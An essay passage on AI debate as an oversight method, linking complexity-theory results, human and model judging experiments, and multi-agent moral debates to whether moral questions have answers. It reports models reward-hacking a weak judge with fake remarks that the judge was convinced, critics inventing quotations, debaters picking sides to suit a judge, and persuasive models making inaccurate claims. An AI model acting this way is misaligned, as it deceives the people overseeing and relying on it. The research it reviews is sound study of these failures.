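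Dai worried that human philosophy is path-dependent, because once people accept a wrong argument, it is hard to talk them out of it. He gave the split between analytic and continental philosophy as an apparent example. He hoped humanity could still make philosophical progress if left to itself, but thought the process too fragile to withstand much outside pressure, such as from systems optimised to win arguments.

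Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the safety case and one of the inventors of AI debate, was more hopeful about getting by with imperfect theories. He said Newton's physics is wrong but still works in a wide range of cases. Dai answered that using Newton's physics to judge debates about physics would be disastrous, especially with an adversary involved. Irving replied that physicists knew the range in which they had tested Newton's theory, and saw its limits long before anyone had a replacement. Debaters could likewise argue that a question lies outside the range where our ideas are reliable, and the judge could leave it unanswered. He accepted that this would fail if only perfect answers were good enough.

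Another researcher in the exchange distinguished questions whose answers exist but take a lot of computation to find from questions with no ground truth, where people can only deliberate and discover what they want to do. This researcher put ethics firmly in the second group, and so thought that choosing the right kind of moral deliberation was a separate problem from getting debate to work.

A Peircean has reason to reject this division, because it leaves out the possibility that one answer would survive every objection even though nobody has an answer key. Dai's worry also leaves room for a moral truth that is hard to reach. By calling the arguments people get stuck on "wrong", he implies that better inquiry would overturn them. The two families pose a worse problem if neither has made a mistake that more inquiry would expose. But a family would have trouble telling from the inside whether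 it was stuck or had reached one of several good end points.

### What AI cannot speed up

Some of MacAskill's colleagues hope that AI will shorten the "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out its values before deciding its long-term future. MacAskill suggested in 2018 that it might take 10,000 years, and some people now talk of weeks or months. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, an article in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, argues that these short estimates treat two processes as one. AI can enormously speed up "learning", which means forming more accurate beliefs where there is a fact of the matter. But "becoming", which means changing what one values and how one decides, takes about a human lifetime.

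An AI system could simulate a person's reflection and report that, after enough thought, she would value a particular crystalline structure above everything else. Torges points out that she doesn't value it now and that the report won't change that. There is also no privileged way of running the simulation, so she would have to choose between procedures that gave different results. Torges allows one narrow exception, for a moral realist who also thinks that anyone who grasps a moral fact will find it overwhelmingly motivating. On that view, learning the fact would be enough to change what she values.

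Torges's two points differ in force against the end-of-inquiry account. On that account, truth depends on what would survive inquiry, so a reliable forecast of where inquiry would lead is evidence about truth even if it persuades nobody. An AI system might correctly tell the uncle that he would give up his belief after ten years of talking to patients. If he shrugged, that would not make his belief any truer. But if the simulations end in different places, and none of them contains an error, there is no single endpoint to forecast. That would count against there being a moral truth at all, and more computing would only reveal the problem sooner.

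### Hope, held one question at a time

A Peircean doesn't have to show that moral inquiry as a whole converges. By 1908 Peirce treated convergence as a hope, and people can hold it for some questions and not others. They can expect an answer about slavery, give up on finding the best possible experience, and leave the grandmother's case open. Peirce's rule against blocking the way of inquiry is a reason not to give up early, because someone who wrongly gives up may never find the answer, while someone who wrongly hopes for one wastes effort.

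The hope of convergence can do harm in other ways. A niece who assumes there is one right answer may keep arguing with her uncle in the hospital corridor instead of sitting with her grandmother, as she would if she thought decent families could differ.

The account also has a logical problem. If inquiry never converges on whether the family may hide the diagnosis, then the claim "they may hide it" (*p*) seems to be neither true nor false, which philosophers call a truth-value gap. Many realists accept bivalence for moral claims and would say that *p* is one or the other, whether or not anyone could ever find out. A pragmatist who asserts the gap also has to deal with a principle that nearly everyone accepts, including Ramsey, that calling a claim true says no more than the claim itself. If *p* is not true, then by this principle not-*p*. If *p* is not false, then not-*p* is not true, so not-not-*p*.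 Anyone who says that *p* is neither true nor false is therefore committed to both not-*p* and not-not-*p*, which is a contradiction.

She can avoid this by neither asserting nor denying bivalence. She says only that she isn't entitled to assume that a question has an answer. This fits Peirce's late position and Misak's treatment of bivalence as a hope, and it is more cautious than Reyes Cárdenas's view, which gives up bivalence outright. She can also keep Heney's working assumption that a moral judgment is either true or false, as long as it remains an assumption. A realist will object that this only describes our ignorance without saying what we are ignorant of. Ronald Dworkin warned in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) that being unsure of the right answer is different from thinking there isn't one, and that the second view needs its own argument.

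There may be no truth about whether the concealment is wrong. In that case there would be no truth that it is all right either, so the uncle would not have permission, though he would probably take it that way.

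## How does AI debate work, and does it find answers that can be checked?

Irving and colleagues designed AI debate for questions that have an answer, even if the judge could never work it out alone. The question of whether a family may hide a diagnosis might not have one. Debate's record on questions with known answers still matters for the grandmother's case, because if it fails on those, people have little reason to trust it on questions they can't check.

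### One path through the argument

Irving and colleagues explain the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One AI system answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first system points out that her passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one finds no way to change the judge's mind and resigns, or they run out of turns.

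The possible statements and replies about Bali form a branching tree, and a debate follows one path through it without listing every reason for and against. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on a vast tree of possible games, but a novice can still learn something about two openings by watching strong players finish one game and counting the score.

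This only works under strict rules. If the first system had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, it should have lost for abandoning Alaska. A system can also win by refuting one of its opponent's points, even if the others stand. But in a family argument, the niece can withdraw a bad point and still be right.

AI debate relies on the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose two systems can see a photograph of a cat and the judge can't. The honest system says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar says that the picture shows a dog on a lawn and that the spot is a blade of grass. The honest system replies that grass would continue above or below the spot, so the liar needs another falsehood that fits everything said so far. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to see. If lying is always this hard, both systems do best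 by being honest, and training should teach them to do so.

Irving and colleagues also want the judge to reward a system that admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. This would suit a moral question that has no answer. But the judge has to be hard to convince, because no debate would settle anything if admitting ignorance always won.

### From a large question to a small one

Irving and colleagues support their conjecture with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time and memory it takes to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If a system may offer it a piece of evidence x, H can also handle any question q whose answer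 is yes exactly when

∃x H(q, x)

or in words, when some x passes H's check. These questions make up the class NP. A very large sudoku is an example, since it is hard to solve but easy to check. If an opponent may then reply with y, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that some x convinces the judge whatever the opponent replies. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, this alternating pattern covers every question in PSPACE. That is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript, even when the problem is complex.

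Suppose two AI systems debate how many prime numbers there are below 16. The right answer is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but one system, the defender, says 7. The judge can add, and can check whether one small number is prime. The defender has to split its total between the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, its count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the other system, the challenger, picks the half it disputes. The defender then splits the count for that half, and so on until one number is left, which the judge can check.

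| Range in dispute | Defender's total | How the defender divides it | What the challenger disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7 and 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11 and 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13 and 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 14 is not prime and 15 is | 15 |

Since 15 is 3 × 5, the defender loses. The judge has checked four sums and one number. Each step halves the range, so a range of about a billion numbers would take only 30 steps. If the defender had said 6, it could have given true counts at every step, leaving the challenger no false half to pick.

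The PSPACE result assumes that both systems play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with real systems and people.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A debate can fail to favor honesty if it is too short. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models the world as a list of features, which two systems reveal one at a time to a judge who reasons perfectly. If each system has N turns and the answer depends on at most N features, the debate reaches the truth, because either system can reveal everything relevant by itself. If the answer depends on more than N features, the verdict can be far off. On this model, a debate about the grandmother with three turns each would be sure to reach the truth only if no more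 than three considerations decided the matter.

Longer debates have a different problem, which theorists call obfuscated arguments. Suppose the defender claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. The challenger can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal any factors, and finding one could take far too long. The challenger therefore knows that at least one of the thousand claims is false, but not which. If it has to dispute just one, it will almost certainly pick a true one and lose. Here it could show the judge the quick test instead, but a complicated argument about economic policy may have no such test. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after arguments like this had appeared in experiments.

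Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing who has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. In the example, the estimator could give each range about a one in a thousand chance of containing a factor, which is enough to undermine the claim that none does. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't show that any of these estimates is wrong.

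Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, with computing power comparable to the prover's. But some true claims lose too. If the number were prime, the same argument would still fail, because a dishonest estimator could take a tiny amount off each of the thousand probabilities. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it finds a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. (The July 2026 version corrects an error in how the original proof defined stability.) Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should in any case be suspicious of an argument that depends on many vague judgments being exactly right. The uncle's case may be like this, if it depends on his mother being terrified by the news, staying terrified, and having nothing she would rather do with the time.

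*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, improves the guarantee. Its protocol lets the challenger win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on the argument's structure. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers correctly support it, and the defender says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the defender is lying about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random catches a lie at least a quarter of the time. If the defender had said only 50 papers did, a single lie might have decided the matter, and the challenger could have objected that the argument was too sensitive.

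When each paper's correctness depends on another 99 subclaims, and each of those on 99 more, there are nearly a million subclaims at the bottom. If the challenger has a one in four chance of success at each level, it catches a lie in at least one debate in 64, so about 300 repetitions give a 99% chance of catching one. In this protocol, honesty is each system's best strategy on every question, not just on average, whatever the other system does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, asking the judge questions without using any information about how she arrives at her answers.

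These guarantees assume perfect players, but real systems have to learn how to play. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, show that learning can go wrong in ways the earlier theory missed. For some problems, two opposing systems never learn the right answers, while two cooperating systems would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Errors by the judge can also greatly increase the number of mistakes the systems make. On some problems, systems can learn with d mistakes if the judge is always right, but if she misjudges k debates, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to d × k. An ordinary learner, who finds out the right answer after each attempt, would make only about k mistakes plus a smaller amount. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that even when a verdict is correct, a system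 can influence the judge's other beliefs by choosing which true statements to make.

### Experiments with an answer key

Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment. The judge, an image-recognition program, identified handwritten digits correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. In the debate, one system named the right digit, another named a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge then chose the right digit 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest system didn't have to commit to a digit in advance.

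In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate reading-comprehension questions in front of weaker judges who could not see the passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews this work. Debate beat "consultancy", in which one system argues for one answer with no opponent, but its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage. Some of the gain therefore came from debaters passing on evidence that the judge lacked. Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were optimised for persuasiveness. This is encouraging, but the debaters in that setting could quote a text.

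Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied questions on which people already had strong views. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. In the debate condition, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In the other condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for a verdict that was wrong about half the time. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, to 60.0%.

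The judges with mainstream beliefs benefited most from hearing both sides. A single adviser lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, while debate raised it from 64.2% to 71.1%. When the single adviser was wrong, about half of the judges who had started out right gave up the correct answer. Sceptical judges also improved with debate, from 62.0% to 69.0%, but they improved with a single adviser too, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

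The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues used a much stronger debater, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and had 507 participants across five conditions. In the debate condition, each participant judged one debate, in which both sides made three statements of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so they began below chance and ended only a little above it. When their answers were pooled by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Consultancy again didn't help.

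Debate did not consistently make AI judges more accurate. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which almost certainly wasn't chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in a minority dropped a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned personalities, they dropped a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

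*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical techniques can move human judges towards the side that uses them, whether or not that side is right.

### Debate as a training signal

Debate was originally meant to train AI systems, so it also matters whether a judge's verdicts make good rewards. In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues had one model write a program or solve a visual logic puzzle, and a second model, the critic, agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right, and the experimenters checked its verdict by running the program or looking up the solution. They tried five pairs of debater and judge.

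Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the pairs and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the judges checked the answers much less often once there was a critic, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

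Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and trained a model through debate on mathematics problems with known answers, with a weaker model as the judge. In the comparison condition, the model only wrote solutions and was rewarded when the judge accepted them. It soon learned to exploit the judge. Nearly all its solutions came to include remarks that imitated the judge or a critic, such as an announcement that the judge was convinced. The judge accepted more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct.

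When Kenton and colleagues trained the model to play a critic as well, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. At its best, the model solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the experimenters rewarded it directly for right answers. When critics could write as much as they liked, they won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge with text, so the experimenters limited them to 150 words or fewer. With a weaker judge, critics invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, training through debate will usually teach systems to exploit the judge.

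### The last step

In all these experiments, someone had the right answers and could tell when the judge was wrong. Without those answers, the researchers who trained a model to please its judge would have seen only that the judge was increasingly satisfied. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether debate's benefits carry over to areas where nobody can verify the answers.

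Moral questions also lack a final step that can be checked, like whether 15 is prime. Irving and colleagues note that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. Suppose a system defends the niece's view by dividing it into two claims, that her grandmother would want to know and that, if so, hiding the news wrongs her. An opponent who disputes the first claim might narrow the debate to what the grandmother said at another family's funeral, and the judge could ask people who were there. An opponent who disputes the second might narrow it to whether a dying woman's wish to know matters more than three months without fear. That question is short and anyone can understand it, but the judge can't look up the answer. People can also dispute the method of division, because they disagree about how to weigh a wish against a fear, whereas everyone agrees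 that the numbers of primes in two halves of a range add up to the total.

The theorems don't fill this gap, because they assume the judge answers the smallest questions correctly. In the framework that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, the right answer to a large question is whatever follows from those small answers. This works in arithmetic, where any competent judge will find that 15 is 3 × 5. But if the uncle judged one debate and the niece another, both debates could go perfectly, reach the same small question, and end in opposite verdicts.

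## What decides the outcome when AI systems debate moral questions?

Nobody can score a moral debate for accuracy, but experimenters can still learn something about what decides it by changing a detail that gives no reason for either answer, such as which system speaks first, and running the debate again. If the verdict changes with the speaking order, something other than reasons decided at least one of the two verdicts.

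Few of these experiments use the original design, in which a separate judge picks the winner. More often, they use multi-agent debate, in which several AI systems act as both debaters and judges. The systems answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own until they agree or run out of rounds.

### Who gives way

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, ran more than 30,000 such debates on 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose the posts that had divided commenters most. The models could blame the poster, the other people, everyone or no one, or ask for more information, and had to explain their verdicts. The researchers told them to change a verdict if necessary, but not just to reach agreement.

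In the first set of debates, two models answered at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Models | Agreed in the first round | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
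| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini, while Gemini changed its own in 412. GPT also cleared the poster of blame in about 80% of first rounds, whereas Claude and Gemini did so in just over half. So when the others came to agree with GPT, they were mostly moving toward the most lenient model's view. These figures don't rule out that GPT had the better reasons. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier experiment suggesting that some models hold on to their moral choices much more firmly than others.

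Sachdeva and van Nuenen also checked whether models that came to agree on a verdict agreed on the reasons for it. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick out up to five values behind each explanation from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. They measured the overlap between two explanations by dividing the number of shared values by the number of distinct values across the two. Two explanations with five values each and three in common score 3/7, or about 0.43, which is typical of models that agreed. When two models disagreed at first but later agreed, the overlap grew by 30–60%. When they never agreed, it grew by only 6–17%. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT's concern with personal liberty, while GPT, when it changed at all, most often adopted empathy and understanding.

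This looks like persuasion by reasons, but a model that switched sides for some other cause would still have to justify its new verdict, and the easiest justification would be the one it had just read. The measure is also rough, because Gemini 2.5 Flash's lists overlapped by only 0.64 when it repeated the task.

### Who speaks first

In the second set of debates, the models spoke in turn, so the second model read the first one's verdict before giving its own. When Claude went first and GPT second, they agreed within one round nearly 90% of the time. When GPT went first, they did so only 40% of the time. GPT hardly ever changed its verdict after giving one, but it usually agreed with Claude if it read Claude's verdict first. Claude's explanations could hardly have been so much better when it went first, so the gap more likely came from whether GPT had already committed to a verdict.

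Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate the models' tendency to stick to a verdict from their tendency to follow others. Each time another model had already given a verdict in the same round, the odds that GPT would give it too rose by a factor of 9.2, enough to raise a 20% chance to about 70%. The factor was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, so the verdicts others had just given had almost no effect on Claude's. When all three models debated, GPT steered more than 70% of the dilemmas towards clearing the poster if it spoke first and Claude last, but the effect vanished if Claude spoke second.

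Changing the instructions made less difference than changing the speaking order. When the prompt gave agreement as much weight as correctness, the models changed their verdicts more often but didn't agree more often. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once, so the outcome for an individual dilemma might be different on a second run. They also point out that the models they tested have been superseded by newer ones that reason at length before answering.

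Speaking last can help too. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, a separate judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided debates in which the second debater could answer each of the first debater's arguments and nobody could reply to the second. In five of six pairings of models, the second debater won far more often than chance would predict. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), whose questions included some ethical ones, reports a similar pattern in groups of three where one agent had false information. The others adopted that agent's answer 0–17% of the time when it spoke first and 24–62% of the time when it spoke last.

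Whether the first or last speaker has an advantage seems to depend on the rules and the models. *When Order Matters* (2026) is about a bias towards the first speaker and reducing it by giving the debaters personalities. An experimenter can cancel such effects by having both sides write at once, or by running every debate in both orders and checking whether the verdicts match, but a family reading a single transcript can't do this.

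### Suiting the judge

A debater can also win by guessing what the judge already thinks. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested whether models do this by asking four of them (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions. It kept the 145 on which every model gave the same answer after the question was reworded. Before a debate, a model read a description of the judge, whose views always clashed with its own, and then chose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty before retribution was told that its judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice.

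The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to prefer, and rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. Claude and Gemini switched more often when they had no opponent, whereas the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates. The models were adapting to a fictional judge, because the actual judge played no character and had instructions to be objective.

All four models won more often when they defended their own view than when they argued against it. The experimenters take this as some support for the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments without being told which ones matched the models' own views, it rated the arguments against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant. The experimenters suggest that lying takes effort and so leads to more elaborate arguments, as it does in people.

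A simpler explanation is that the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions, since developers train their models on much of the same text. A debater that argued for its own view would then often have been arguing for what the judge already thought, and could have won with a worse argument. The judge chose the same side of a given dilemma about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing for it, which fits this explanation. But the judge would also have been this consistent if one side of most dilemmas really had the better case. The experimenters couldn't tell these explanations apart because they didn't ask the judge for its opinion before each debate. Carro and colleagues later did this with human judges.

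The standard that the judge applies can reverse a result by itself. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, had two copies of OpenAI's o4-mini debate whether free will exists, one as an empiricist and the other as a believer in the supernatural. A third copy scored each challenge and each reply for logic and for ethics, and combined the two:

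score = w₁ × logic + w₂ × ethics, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

When the judge considered only logic, or balanced logic and ethics, the empiricist won. When it considered only ethics, using a duty-based theory, the believer won, though the arguments were similar. Giovannelli and Kent ran each version ten times. The reversal is not very surprising, since nobody would seriously settle whether free will exists by asking about duties. In the grandmother's case, though, one judge could reasonably start from the duty not to lie and another from how much the news would hurt her. Much of the disagreement between the niece and the uncle is about which of those standards to use.

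Training a model on moral arguments can make its verdicts more consistent without making them more independent of the user. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that practised moral argument and rewarded itself for it. Reversing the order of the two options changed its verdict on 14.3% of highly ambiguous dilemmas before the training and 6.6% afterwards. The trained model also hedged much less when it gave advice. But it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often, 7.5% of the time instead of 5.2%. In 44% of cases, about as many as before, it sided with each party to a quarrel when that party told the story. If such a model were the judge, the uncle and the niece could each describe the family's secret and each be told they were right.

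### Assigned characters

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, varied the debaters. They had models play 500 characters, each a combination of age, gender, country, social class, political outlook and personality, and judge 131 quarrels from the same Reddit forum. Human raters' average verdict was exactly in the middle on every quarrel. Political outlook and personality made the most difference to the models' first verdicts. Right-wing authoritarian characters put the most blame on the person telling the story, and left-wing libertarian characters put the least. Pairs that disagreed then debated for up to five rounds. Authoritarian characters took longer to agree than libertarian ones and did so less often.

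People's politics affect their moral judgments too, so this is not a defect in itself, and a judge who hears from many characters may hear more reasons. How a model behaves when nobody has given it a character matters more. Without one, GPT-4o blamed the storyteller slightly more than the human raters did, whereas GPT-4.1, a later model from the same company, cleared the poster in most of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates. The two experiments used different quarrels and different scales, but a user who asked both models about the same family might well get different answers. Liu and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, all of which are now old.

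Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, staged debates on 362 contentious topics between two copies of a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B. One copy played an analyst seeking the truth, and the other an ethicist trying to persuade. Software compared the meaning of their final statements on a scale where 1 means identical. The average score was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. Reza concludes that such models strongly tend to seek agreement, and more so in longer debates. The evidence for this is weak, because two opposing statements about the same topic are bound to have a lot in common, and the gain from four more rounds is only about a seventh of the typical variation between debates. A second experiment, with the larger model gpt-oss-20B, is more informative. Two debaters told to be contrary agreed more when the moderator tried to build consensus than when it stayed neutral.

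### Reasons or headcounts

A model that changes its verdict may be responding to the reasons it has read, or only to the others' disagreement. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Who Convinced Whom?*. They tested three small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on 2,400 questions, a third of them about values. Three copies of a model answered each question, read each other's messages and answered again. For comparison, the copies also reconsidered their answers without seeing the others'.

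Batra and colleagues split the messages into answers and reasoning, and showed the models each part separately. On questions about values, the reasoning accounted for 66–70% of the pull towards the other copy's answer. This is the best evidence from these experiments that arguments matter. But reasoning usually makes its conclusion obvious even without the final line, so some of that pull may have come from the answer. The result also doesn't show that good arguments have more influence than bad ones.

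They then made the models answer immediately after reading the messages, before writing any reasoning of their own. For Qwen, 65.4% of the answers that changed during a debate had already reached their new value at that point, compared with 22.3% when the copies reconsidered alone. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. When a model changes its answer, much of the reasoning it writes therefore explains a change that has already happened. People also sometimes see the force of an argument before they can spell it out, so this doesn't prove that the models ignored the reasons in the messages. But it does make their written explanations poor evidence of why their answers changed, which weakens the case that persuasion caused the growing overlap in values.

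A message's apparent source also mattered. When Batra and colleagues relabelled another copy's message as the model's own earlier opinion, without altering a word, the model moved towards it. The effect was about 40 times as large as the effect of changing the message's position. Models also gave more weight to a source with a good record on similar questions than to a professor. That is sensible in chemistry, but it is hard to say what a good record on moral questions would be when nobody has a verified set of answers.

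Agreement became less informative the longer the copies talked. Suppose ρ is the correlation between the copies' being right or wrong. Then three copies are worth

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent opinions. If their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, ρ is 0 and n is 3. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and n is 1. After twelve rounds of debate n was between 1.02 and 1.07, and after twelve rounds of reconsidering alone it was between 1.70 and 2.10. Batra and colleagues could calculate this only for questions with a reference answer, but the copies also converged on the others. Three copies that all condemn the family's secret after a long debate are worth little more than one. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a single round was enough to remove almost all disagreement. A check that had corrected some mistakes before the debate corrected none afterwards,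 because it needed disagreement to work on.

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied larger groups by simulating about 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents. The agents exchanged short messages for eight rounds, and each knew which of its contacts were friendly and which were not. On mathematics problems with two possible answers, the groups tended to move towards the correct one, and majorities changed from wrong to correct more often than the reverse. On political statements, such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy", majorities moved from the political left to the right more often than the reverse.

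El and colleagues then tried to predict what each agent would say next without reading any of the messages. In simplified form, their formula for the chance that an agent agrees with a statement is

P(agree) = σ(aF + bU + g), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

F adds up the latest opinions of the agent's friendly contacts, counting +1 for each that agrees and −1 for each that disagrees, and U does the same for its unfriendly contacts. The term g is the agent's own leaning, estimated from its character and the question, and a and b are fitted to the data. On political statements, the formula scored 75–86% on a measure that gives equal weight to opinions that changed and opinions that didn't. A version that used only the agent's own leaning scored 46–61%, and always predicting no change would score 50%.

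So a formula that uses only how an agent's contacts voted, and not their reasons, can predict most of what the agent does next. The agents may still have responded to reasons, because every message paired a vote with a reason for it. But the formula should have done worse if some reasons had been much more convincing than others. On the mathematics problems, agents with the right answer did influence others more than agents with the wrong one, as one would expect if good reasons have some effect. On vaccination, there is no similar way to find out which side should have had more influence.

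El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same characters, question and connections, and the runs often ended differently. A single debate between such agents is therefore weak evidence even of what the same agents would conclude in another run. Most of their models were small, but they also tested a group of 64 agents split evenly between GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The formula scored 81.9% on political statements in that group, so votes predict opinions in much newer models too. That test doesn't show whether those models defer to an earlier speaker, as GPT-4.1 did, or choose sides to suit the judge, as o3 did.

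### Persuading people

In the original design for AI debate, the judge is a person, and the largest body of evidence on how AI systems persuade people comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults of particular opinions on 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Across the conditions they tested, people moved an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up with one of the models, 36–42% of the effect remained a month later.

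The models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence. They then moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructing them to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction to persuade. Giving them information about the listener so they could tailor their arguments, which many people had feared, added less than half a point on average. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points or so.

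The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of them and rated 81% as accurate, but the share fell as the models became more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A method that picked the reply that seemed likely to be most persuasive made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points. Such a system would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them would be inaccurate.

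However, falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people. When the experimenters told one model to make up facts, it made more false claims but didn't change more minds. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making so many claims. This is mildly good news for AI debate, because a debater can refuse to invent facts without becoming less persuasive. But a debater that makes only claims it can support will probably make fewer of them, and the number of claims is what persuaded people.

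A second study, in *Nature*, found a smaller effect on voters. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*).

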